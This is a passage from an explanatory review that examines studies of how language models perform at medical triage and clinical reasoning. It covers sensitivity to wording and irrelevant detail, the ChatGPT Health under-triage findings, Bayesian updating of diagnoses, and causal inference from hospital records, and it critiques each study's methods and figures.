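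| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewriting, where the physicians' majority view stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

GPT-4o and Qwen were about as accurate as the physicians on the original cases, but Qwen was far less stable. Tone had the largest effect on both models. The emphatic version lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9. MedGemma, a model that Google adapted for medicine, was the most stable, but it scored 74.2%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84% to 86% on these questions.

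Some changes in the models' recommendations could be dangerous. One cancer patient reported a week of "difficulty swallowing" and pain, and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient had "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Physicians recommended a visit and tests for both versions. Four of the five models recommended both for the original message but neither for the uncertain version. In another case, a similar rewrite of a message about stomach pain and a spicy lunch led all five models to recommend tests that they had not recommended before and that the physicians thought unnecessary.

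"Some difficulty swallowing" sounds slightly milder than "difficulty swallowing", so the change isn't perfectly irrelevant. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same (last column of the table). This makes the models' drops more convincing, but it also nearly guarantees that the physicians look stable, because it excludes every case where their majority view changed.

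When only the patient's gender changed, the physicians' majority view on managing at home changed in 23% of cases, which the researchers set aside. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so the comparison is between two groups of three doctors, and much of the 23% may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second group to read the unchanged cases. On the Reddit posts, the emphatic rewrite lowered the physicians' accuracy by 5 points, about as much as it lowered Llama's and half as much as it lowered GPT-4o's. The physicians were more stable than most of the models, but by less than the table suggests.

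All five models are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other four are open models much smaller than today's strongest systems.

### Eye colour, chocolate and psychiatric risk

Real patient records contain many irrelevant details. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, studied how such details affect the scores language models give for a psychiatric patient's risk of hospitalization. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant features such as current diagnosis and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 supposedly irrelevant features, five at a time, including eye color, favorite season and whether the patient likes chocolate. Four models scored every version of each patient five times under each of four sets of instructions, producing 44,000 scores.

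For each patient, the researchers averaged the five scores and measured how far the average had moved from the one for the original profile:

instability = | average score with added features − average score without them |

The researchers report that irrelevant features made the scores less stable across all models and instructions, but their detailed results are more mixed. They tested whether instability grew as more of these features were added, using a strict threshold for significance because they ran many tests. By my count, the trend met that threshold in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and instructions.

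It held for GPT-4o mini under all four sets of instructions, for Llama 3.3 under three, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one and for Gemini 2.5 Flash under none.

The researchers also found that instability rose most when the first five features were added. Random variation could produce much of that jump. The original profile has an instability of zero by definition, so the first comparison with any other set of runs is bound to show a rise. For example, if five runs on a profile average 4.2 and five more runs on the same profile average 4.4, the formula gives an instability of 0.2 although nothing has changed. The audit did not include a second set of runs on the unchanged profiles, which would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

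Some of the added features, such as exercise and relationship status, may be relevant, since a psychiatrist might well ask about them. Others are harder to defend as relevant. In the models' explanations, having a driving licence added 0.5 to one patient's risk, and being bilingual subtracted 0.5 from another's. But some of the instructions required the features' contributions to add up exactly to the score, which pushes a model to give every feature a number. The audit also didn't set a score at which a clinician would act, so we can't tell from it how many patients would have received different care.

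### Old reports about other parts of the body

Software that fetches pages from a patient's chart can easily fetch the wrong ones. Restrepo and colleagues tested how such pages affect eight models that read both images and text. Each model had to decide whether a chest X-ray was normal, using the image and its accompanying text. The researchers used 1,000 X-rays, half of them abnormal, and placed up to five invented older reports before the current one. Four of these covered a brain scan, an abdominal scan, a wrist ultrasound and a knee X-ray. The old reports were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal.

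| | Accuracy without old reports | Accuracy with old reports | Highest negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% | 18.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 70% | as low as 53% | 21.1% |

The old reports had almost no effect on the two frontier models (the strongest models from leading companies). These models were also the most consistent when the researchers asked the same question in four ways. Medical training didn't reliably help, since MedGemma 1.5 lost 14 points while the earlier MedGemma lost only 4.

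The fifth old report was a chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. A radiologist would normally want to see an earlier chest X-ray, so this report is misleading rather than irrelevant, which makes the test harsher than described.

The reported flip rates may also be too low, because the researchers seem to have divided by all the cases instead of only those the model had got right. In another part of the study, they replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%. At least 66 of every 83 right answers must have become wrong, a negative flip rate of about 80%, but the paper gives 66%. If the researchers calculated the rates for the old reports in the same way, Janus-Pro's worst rate was actually about 30%, while GPT-5's was still only about 3%.

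In the same experiment, the frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed their answers when the researchers swapped the X-ray instead of the text, and both scored 83% with no image at all. Although they could disregard a report about a knee, they also largely disregarded the X-ray they were supposed to read.

### ChatGPT Health and the four vignettes

The best-known test of this kind concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then produced 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and gender, adding or omitting a remark from family or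 friends, and adding or omitting an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 prompts once, by choosing one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the correct answers, and for half of the scenarios they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. Where D was the only acceptable answer, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It also recommended an unnecessary doctor's visit in 65% of responses to the mildest cases.

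The 52% figure received wide attention, but it comes from only four vignettes about two patients. One has an asthma attack and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After a reviewer questioned the small number of vignettes, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Under-triage with measurements | Under-triage with symptoms and history only |
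|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Without the asthma patient, the original rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%. With the textbook emergencies included, it would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. None of these figures is the true rate of under-triage, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. Sixteen variants of one vignette are also not equivalent to 16 different patients. One reviewer pointed out that if the variations hardly affect the answer, the researchers have not really tested the service 960 times.

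The asthma case is still worrying. The patient has wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the version with measurements includes a raised carbon dioxide level, which the researchers treat as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, said in its announcement *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that ChatGPT Health identified early warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting. It often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The error was consistent, since the answer was C in 28 of 32 responses.

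OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. The study's peer reviewers had raised a similar objection. In their published response, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one wording of the prompt and that open-ended answers might have been more hedged. They argued that real messages are less complete than their vignettes, so performance in practice was unlikely to be better.

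### When a friend says it is nothing

Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's answers, although the study was too small to rule out important differences. The remarks from family or friends, which played down the symptoms, probably did have an effect. In scenarios with two acceptable answers, the recommendation differed from the one for the basic version in 13.3% of responses with a remark, compared with 3.3% of responses without one. The 3.3% roughly indicates the background variation. In the more urgent cases with a single correct answer, the remarks didn't increase under-triage.

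A friend's remark playing down the symptoms may be relevant. Someone who lives with the patient may know that he always looks pale, or that he has had the same pain for years. Even an opinion given without reasons can be slightly informative. Suppose 10 of every 100 people with certain symptoms are seriously ill, and friends play down the symptoms of 4 of those 10 and 54 of the other 90. Then 4 of the 58 people whose friends play down their symptoms are seriously ill, which is 7%, compared with 10% of everyone with those symptoms. A sensible adviser could take that into account, but it would change the advice only in borderline cases.

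ChatGPT Health's answers did change mainly in borderline cases, but not consistently in the direction this reasoning predicts. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 became less urgent and 19 became more urgent. Only 8 of the changes occurred without a remark, so at least 11 of the 32 that followed a remark were towards more urgent care. A reviewer described the remarks as "false reassurance/alarm", and if some of them were alarming, that would explain part of this. Almost all the changes stayed within the range the physicians had accepted, so the result shows that the remarks made the advice less predictable, but not that they made it unsafe.

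ChatGPT Health's suicide crisis banner, which displays the number of a crisis line, shows a clearer failure of stability. For one patient with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without blood tests and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal blood tests have no bearing on whether this patient needs the crisis line, and random variation can't plausibly explain a change from 16 to 0. In another scenario, though, the banner appeared more often with test results than without them. The banner may also come from separate software rather than the language model.

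### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 52% came from how the test was set up. They didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In their first study, the researchers wrote 17 scenarios of their own. Five models answered them first in the original test's exam format, which required a letter and allowed no clarifying questions, and then as ordinary patient messages with free-text answers. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% with the ordinary messages. For an asthma case, the researchers changed only the answer format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it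 every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

An early version of the paper concluded from this that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but the second study didn't support that. The researchers ran six models on the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, remarks and other details, in four formats. A physician checked that the rewritten patient messages kept the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that didn't.

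| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message | letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now did slightly worse than the original format, and requiring the model to answer a naturally worded message with a letter did best. The first study had changed several things at once, including the instructions before the case, and some of its patient messages left out measurements. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim about natural conversation and changed "not model capability" in the paper's title to "not only model capability".

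The 17% isn't directly comparable with the original 52%, which covers all 16 variants. On the same four basic vignettes, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one, or 25%. That result was partly luck, because ChatGPT Health gave the correct answer to the asthma vignette without measurements in only one of its 16 variants, which happened to be the basic version. If it had answered C there too, the rate would have been 50%.

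### Is the model unstable, or the measurement?

The 50% under-triage in free text is less alarming than it looks, because many of the answers counted as under-triage told the patient to get help the same day. All of these under-triage answers were scored as category C, "within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or a check was impossible. The scale has no category for "today", and the two LLMs that scored the answers were instructed to ignore such contingency plans, so they often chose C.

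Part of the instability comes from the scoring. The two LLM judges disagreed about 11.5% of the free-text answers to the patient messages. A physician who reviewed 15 difficult answers always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but agreed with the official answer about urgency in only 6. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. If doctors disagree about the correct answer, some of the answers marked wrong are ones a doctor might give.

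Scoring may not explain everything. The researchers collected a new response for each format instead of scoring the same response in different ways, so the models may really have given less urgent advice in free text. In that case the free-text result would be the more important one for patients, who read sentences rather than letters. A plan that depends on checking ketones also depends on the patient having test strips and following the instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. They propose conversations with scripted replies, so that a model can ask its questions and receive answers before anyone scores it. (Probes of smaller models on the same cases were equally unable to settle how the format has its effect.)

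The answer format is also part of any product that uses a model, so a hospital whose triage software needs a letter will get the model's behaviour when it answers with a letter. In a further experiment, the researchers told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and distinguish how serious a condition is from how soon it needs treatment. Compared with plain free text, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the patient messages rose from 74% to 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81% to 67%. These are single runs, but they suggest that instructions tested on one model may not suit its replacement.

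To isolate instability in the model itself, a tester has to keep the format and scoring fixed and change only the patient's story. A smaller experiment in the first study did this using the original prompts, in which the model states its answer letter directly. For the diabetic patient without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency department in all 8 variants that had no remark from family or friends, but in only 1 of the 8 that included one. If the remark had no effect, a gap that large would occur about once in 700 such tests. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 16 variants.

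## Do recommendations change correctly when the patient's facts, timeline or treatment change?

GPT-5.2 correctly sent the diabetic patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants of the case. A program that sent every patient there would have done the same, so testers also have to change a detail that should alter the advice and check whether the advice changes correctly.

When a patient's facts change, a model's estimate should move in the right direction and by the right amount. Suppose a patient on warfarin has a 6% risk of bleeding inside the skull after a fall, and the risk would be 2% without the drug. If a tester removes the warfarin from the case, the model's estimate should drop from 6% to 2%. An increase would be in the wrong direction. A drop to 5% would be too small, and a hospital that scans everyone above 3% would still scan this patient unnecessarily.

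### Metformin and failing kidneys

A fact about a patient often matters only in combination with another. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, is safe for most people. But the kidneys remove it from the body, so if they are failing, it can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested whether six models could combine such facts.

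One test item describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is 25, and doctors should not give metformin when eGFR is below 30. The model has to say whether this description entails, contradicts or leaves open ("neutral") a statement that the treatment should control her blood sugar, lower her risk of heart disease and protect her kidneys. The official answer is "contradiction". One response cited the danger and chose that label. Another, to the same text, chose "neutral" on the grounds that metformin is not known for protecting kidneys.

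A separate true-or-false question checks whether the model knows the medical fact, here that the dose is unsafe with such poor kidney function. The models answered 91.8% of these knowledge questions correctly, but only 25% of the main questions (the paper's detailed results average nearer 21%). On items like the metformin one, which combine several facts, they averaged 4% accuracy. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the "structured, composable internal representations" needed to use it.

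The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers didn't examine any activations, so the claim about internal representations rests entirely on the models' answers, which have other possible explanations. Guessing among the three labels would score 33%, and a model that reasoned badly would sometimes pick the right one by luck. An average of 4% therefore suggests that the models consistently understood the task differently from the people who wrote it.

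The instructions make such a misunderstanding likely. They tell the model to use "established medical knowledge" for the knowledge question, but for the main question they ask only how two pieces of text are related. The paper also defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true. By that definition, "neutral" is defensible, because metformin may well lower this woman's blood sugar while putting her in danger.

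The answer key has a similar problem with cause and effect. In one item, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a silver cream, and the model has to judge whether the cream speeds up healing. The effect of the cream is

P(healed | do(cream)) − P(healed | do(no cream))

and the study had no untreated group from which to estimate the second term. The cream may or may not work, and the paper's discussion accordingly praises a response that answered "neutral". But the template for these items lists "contradiction" as the correct label.

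Some of the responses are wrong even if these objections are right. One accepted that pneumonia was "ruled out" because it was unlikely. Another ranked injection-site pain as the greatest risk in a trial where three patients had heart attacks, because the pain was more common. A third followed a doctor's mistake, which is worrying in software meant to give a second opinion. The woman in the story had a fever, painful urination and bacteria in her urine, but the response rejected a urinary infection because the doctor had blamed a pulled muscle.

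The scores are hard to interpret as a ranking of reasoning ability. Each type of task had only ten items, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored at least 25% on the items about risk, while OpenAI's much more capable o3 scored 0%. None of the items changes a fact about the patient. A direct test would raise the woman's eGFR from 25 to 90 and check whether the model stops objecting to the dose.

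### When the model has to change the case

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) had models change the facts of a case themselves. Six models first answered 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. For each question, the researchers then picked a different answer option. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make this option correct, then answer the question again.

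One patient weighs 50 kg and needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The question gives the volume through which the drug spreads (60 mL per kg of body weight) and the target concentration (0.5 units per mL), so the dose is

60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units

To make 3,000 units correct, MedGemma changed the patient's weight to 100 kg, which is exactly right in both direction and size.

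Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) counted as valid. The others failed for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The model's answer stayed the same after its change | 385 |
| The model changed more of the case than necessary | 175 |
| The model restated the target answer instead of changing a fact | 104 |
| The software could not read the output | 8 |

MedGemma and a model derived from DeepSeek R1 had similar accuracy on the original questions (87.1% and 81.6%). But MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts and the other model in only 10.0%, so examination scores are evidently a poor guide to this skill.

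A failed attempt doesn't always involve a wrong answer, though. GPT-4o mini was asked to alter a case of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, so that a different biopsy finding would be the most specific one. It only changed the patient's sex from male to female, then gave the same answer as before. That answer was still correct, because a patient's sex doesn't affect how Crohn's disease looks under a microscope. The researchers also chose the first alternative on the list as the target, and some alternatives can't be made correct by one small change.

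The test can also be too generous. An attempt counted as valid if the model's own answer switched to the target and an automated judge found the change to the case small and plausible. So a model could pass by making an irrelevant change and then wrongly accepting the target. GPT-4o mini judged 837 of the 900 attempts, MedGemma judged the rest, and no clinician checked them. The test also differs from practice, where the patient or the laboratory supplies the new fact and the model only has to respond to it.

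Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a way to test how a model responds to changes without needing an answer key. The model answers a question, answers again after a change, and answers a third time after the change is reversed. For example, if a model is told that a patient on warfarin had never taken it, and then that the patient does take it after all, it should return to its original advice. They tried the test on mathematics and programming problems, not medical ones. Most models were accurate more often than they were consistent on school mathematics, but were generally consistent more often than accurate on programming. However, a model that ignored both changes would pass the test. The models also wrote all three answers in one continuous text, so they could copy the first answer when writing the third.

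### How far a test result should move the diagnosis

When a new finding arrives, probability theory specifies how large the change should be. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common a finding is among people with the disease, divided by how common it is among people without it. Suppose a blood test for a clot in the lung is positive in 90% of people who have a clot and 20% of people who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5, and a negative result has one of 10/80, or 0.125. If a patient has a 10% chance of a clot, the odds are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies those odds by 4.5, making them 4.5 to 9, or a probability of 33%.

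| Chance of a clot before the test (illustrative) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |

The same positive test result should raise the estimated probability of a clot by 3 percentage points in one patient and by 32 in another. A model that has learned only that a positive test suggests a clot will always raise its estimate, but often by the wrong amount.

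Bayes' rule also implies that repeating a result should change nothing, because the second mention has a likelihood ratio of 1. Nor should the order of the findings matter, since multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product. (Each ratio has to allow for the findings already known.)

Medical schools test a similar skill with script concordance tests. A question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a finding. The student rates how much the finding supports or weakens the proposal, typically on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experts has answered the same question, and the student's answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it. If six of ten experts chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0, a student earns a full mark for +1 and half a mark for +2, which gets the direction right but not the size.

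*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten datasets. The study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek often did worse than senior residents because they were overconfident. Overconfidence here is an error in how far a model shifts its judgment. But the test measures agreement with experts, so a model that calculated the correct shift would lose marks wherever the panel had misjudged it.

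*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had models gather information about a case in stages, as in an oral examination. Models whose confidence moved more, in either direction, tended to improve more in accuracy, so making every shift smaller wouldn't solve the problem.

### Knowing when the evidence is sufficient

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,050 cases from published case reports. Each case has ten candidate diagnoses and about 26 observations, which the model sees one at a time. After each observation, the model either waits for the next one or commits to a diagnosis, which ends the case. Three other LLMs marked each case's sufficiency point, the earliest point at which the evidence rules out all nine wrong diagnoses. The researchers kept only cases where all three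 agreed.

The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, committed before the sufficiency point in 99.1% of cases. Larger models did so less often, but many of them waited too long or never answered. Reasoning mode made early commitment much more common. With it on, all seven models tested committed early in at least 94% of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%.

In cases where a model was still waiting at the sufficiency point, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. The models could usually recognise the disease by then but were poor at deciding when to commit.

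The researchers next shuffled the observations that came before the sufficiency point. The final outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this may be random variation, and the figures include cases where the model answered in only one of the two orders. A model that commits early will also have read different observations in each order. But early commitment can't fully explain the changes, because outcomes often differed even when the model reached the sufficiency point in both orders. At that point, the models assigned almost the same probabilities to the ten candidates in both orders.

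In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues inserted a finding that pointed towards a wrong diagnosis. A strongly misleading finding reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than a weakly misleading one. Some shift towards the wrong diagnosis is correct, because the finding supports it. But the models also shifted when the finding arrived after the evidence had excluded that diagnosis, when they should hardly have shifted at all.

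When the researchers blocked every commitment before the sufficiency point, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 points. A hospital couldn't do this, since it doesn't know in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. Feng and colleagues therefore built EVD-Harness, a program that controls an unchanged LLM. It stores every observation outside the model and looks up which findings distinguish similar diseases. The LLM proposes a diagnosis, then has to explain in a separate call why the evidence favours it, quoting exact passages from the patient's record. The program waits for more evidence if the explanation leaves an important gap, or if it still can't find the quotations in the record after one attempt to correct them.

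| LLM alone → with EVD-Harness | Accuracy | Cases without an answer | Diagnoses that change on reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 59.8% → 8.4% | 44.5% → 2.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 5.3% → 2.9% | 32.1% → 0.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 2.7% → 2.4% | 37.4% → 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 39.3% → 1.3% | 33.0% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 16.4% → 6.0% | 28.5% → 4.5% |

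Unanswered cases count as errors, which explains most of the largest gain. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.8 left most cases unanswered, and its accuracy on those it did answer was about 85%, compared with about 93% with the harness. The drop in order effects is more impressive because it occurred in every model. In a smaller test on 200 cases, removing the disease reference lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the review of the proposed diagnosis lowered it by 3.5 to 9 points.

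This benchmark does not penalize waiting, but a doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics before the tests come back, so committing before the sufficiency point is not always a mistake in practice. LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8 itself, set most of the sufficiency points, and people checked only some of them. The quotation check confirms that a passage is in the record, but not that it supports the diagnosis.

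### Predicting what happens next

In all these tests, the patient's condition stays the same while information about it grows. Real patients get better or worse, and the timing of events can show what caused what. A rash that appeared on Monday can't be a reaction to penicillin that the patient first took on Tuesday. If a tester swaps the two dates, the advice about penicillin should change.

To create questions about a patient's future, Willems and colleagues had an LLM read a report from the patient's file and write a question and answer about it. The software then picked a random earlier date as the present, and the model being tested saw only the reports up to that date. A final check removed questions whose answers were obvious from those reports. The researchers produced 164,911 questions about 9,733 real intensive care patients and 53,612 about patients invented by an LLM.

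On the intensive care notes, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 answered more than half of the questions correctly, and both were only slightly above half. Further training on such questions raised the accuracy of three small open models by 12 to 22 percentage points, to between 43% and 46%.

Getting half of the answers right is better than guessing, because the questions have no fixed options. But no clinicians took the test, so nobody knows how well a doctor would do. The future is also partly unpredictable. If a complication has a 60% chance of occurring, even a perfect forecaster would predict it and be wrong 40% of the time. Willems and colleagues therefore use the scores only to compare models.

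Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the researchers checked only some of its judgments by hand. A question drawn from a later report may also reveal some of what happened later. For example, a question about what a second brain scan will show reveals that someone ordered one.

Willems and colleagues accept that even a high score would not qualify an LLM as a medical world model. The old pneumonia predictions show why. The researchers' proposed next steps are a comparison with clinicians and tests with counterfactual questions.

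Conventional statistical models are still better than LLMs at predicting specific outcomes. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues compared 15 LLMs with six conventional models on seven outcomes in intensive care. For death in hospital, the best LLM reached an AUC of 0.87 on one of their two datasets, against 0.91 for the best conventional model. For readmission within 30 days, the best LLM scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, against 0.73. The conventional models had the advantage of training on 6,600 patients from the same databases, and the LLMs are one or two generations old.

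### Simulating a whole hospital stay

Errors can accumulate when a model simulates a patient over many steps, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. *EHRWorld* measured this on 579 hospital stays. The model receives the real doctors' orders, such as drugs and blood tests, and predicts the test results. In the next-step version, it also gets the patient's real results up to that point, while in the full version, which runs from admission to discharge, it gets its own earlier predictions instead. *EHRWorld* compared existing LLMs with its own 14-billion-parameter model, trained on roughly 110,000 stays.

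| Score (1 is perfect) | Next step | Full stay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, overall | 0.717 | 0.618 |
| Trained model, overall | 0.839 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.2, numbers within 25% of the real value | 0.789 | 0.674 |
| Trained model, numbers within 25% of the real value | 0.806 | 0.716 |
| GPT-5.2, results in words | 0.620 | 0.553 |
| Trained model, results in words | 0.928 | 0.913 |

GPT-5.2 kept 86% of its overall score over the full stay, and the trained model kept 91%. (The paper gives 92.6% for the trained model, which doesn't match the scores it reports.) An early error puts the simulated patient in a condition the real patient was never in, much as a detour put the taxi-route network on an unfamiliar corner.

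About four-fifths of the trained model's lead across the full stay comes from results reported in words, such as those of bacterial cultures. Training on a hospital's records may have taught the model how that hospital phrases its results, which helps on the test but isn't knowledge of the body. The lead on numerical results is much smaller, and a prediction within 25% of the true value can still be dangerously wrong. For example, a blood potassium of 6.0 mmol/L can disturb the heart's rhythm, but a prediction of 4.8, which is normal, is only 20% lower. A separate score for predicting whether each result is normal or abnormal should catch such errors, and on that score the trained model led by only 0.667 to 0.627 across the full stay.

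The paper describes the training as "causal", but this means only that the model learns to predict events in the order they happened. Its input includes the diagnoses from the discharge summary, which no doctor has at admission. The simulated patient receives the same treatment as the real one, so the researchers didn't test whether the model could predict the result of a different treatment. They leave that to future work.

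### Why records alone don't reveal a treatment's effect

Such a test would be hard to run on hospital records, because doctors give treatments to the patients who seem to need them. In this example, a drug helps everyone, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| Deaths (illustrative) | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
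| Mildly ill patients | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Overall, patients who received the drug died nearly twice as often as the others. If the records include severity, an analyst can correct for it by averaging over the two groups in the proportions in which they occur among all patients, which here is half and half:

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

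P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

The drug therefore prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. But if the doctors had judged severity by how ill the patients looked and never written it down, only the bottom row of the table would remain, and a harmful drug given at random could produce the same row. More records wouldn't distinguish the two possibilities. The correction also fails if every severely ill patient gets the drug, much as the pneumonia records included hardly any asthma patients who stayed at home.

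A simulator that learned from these records could predict the deaths accurately and still advise against a drug that saves lives. An LLM may have read about trials of the drug, and it can use remarks such as "looks very unwell" that a table of laboratory results leaves out. But checking its predictions against the records can't show whether this information is enough for it to judge the drug correctly, because each record contains the outcome of only one treatment.

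### Giving the software an explicit causal model

A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Software can use it to calculate the effects of interventions. Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, argue that such networks are better suited to causal questions than LLMs are. They tested whether six LLMs could at least help build them, by comparing the arrows the LLMs proposed with those medical experts had drawn in two graphs. One graph has 13 variables related to complications of pregnancy, and the other has eight related to brain injury in children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

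The LLMs did badly when the researchers asked about one pair of variables at a time. Their answers often had each variable causing the other. For the children's graph, the researchers had to delete 20 of Llama's 46 arrows to remove such loops.

Showing the models all the variables at once helped considerably. The pregnancy graph has 156 ordered pairs of variables. The LLMs' graphs were wrong about how changing the first variable would affect the second for 38 to 54 of those pairs, while algorithms that work only from the patients' data were wrong for 81 to 92 on average. The LLMs had evidently learned causal knowledge from text that the data alone didn't reveal. Their error rate is still far too high for choosing treatments, although the experts acknowledge that their own graphs are incomplete.

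This evidence is too weak to support Mathur and colleagues' statement that LLMs "cannot reason", but it does support their suggestion to have an LLM draft the graph and then correct it with expert knowledge and data. Removing arrows that didn't fit the data usually improved the children's graph, but it made most of the complete pregnancy graphs slightly worse.

Giving causal information to an LLM has also had limited success. When Wang and colleagues used causal discovery algorithms to select the variables an LLM would see, its predictions improved only a little. They think this is mainly because hospital data often violate the algorithms' strict assumptions. The LLMs were more useful for correcting the algorithms' choice of variables.

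A clinician can inspect the arrows in an explicit model and disagree with one, as with ABEL. But the model can reason only about the variables that someone has included. The pregnancy graph includes smoking and blood pressure, but not a drug that the woman started last week, which an LLM can read in a sentence. A developer could combine the two by having an LLM read the notes and enter the facts into a causal network, which would then calculate the effects of each treatment. None of these studies tested such a combination on treatment decisions. It would still be vulnerable to reading errors. If the LLM enters "takes warfarin" for a patient who stopped two years ago, the network will calculate the risk as if the patient still took it.

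## Can a clinician tell from the answer that the model is wrong?

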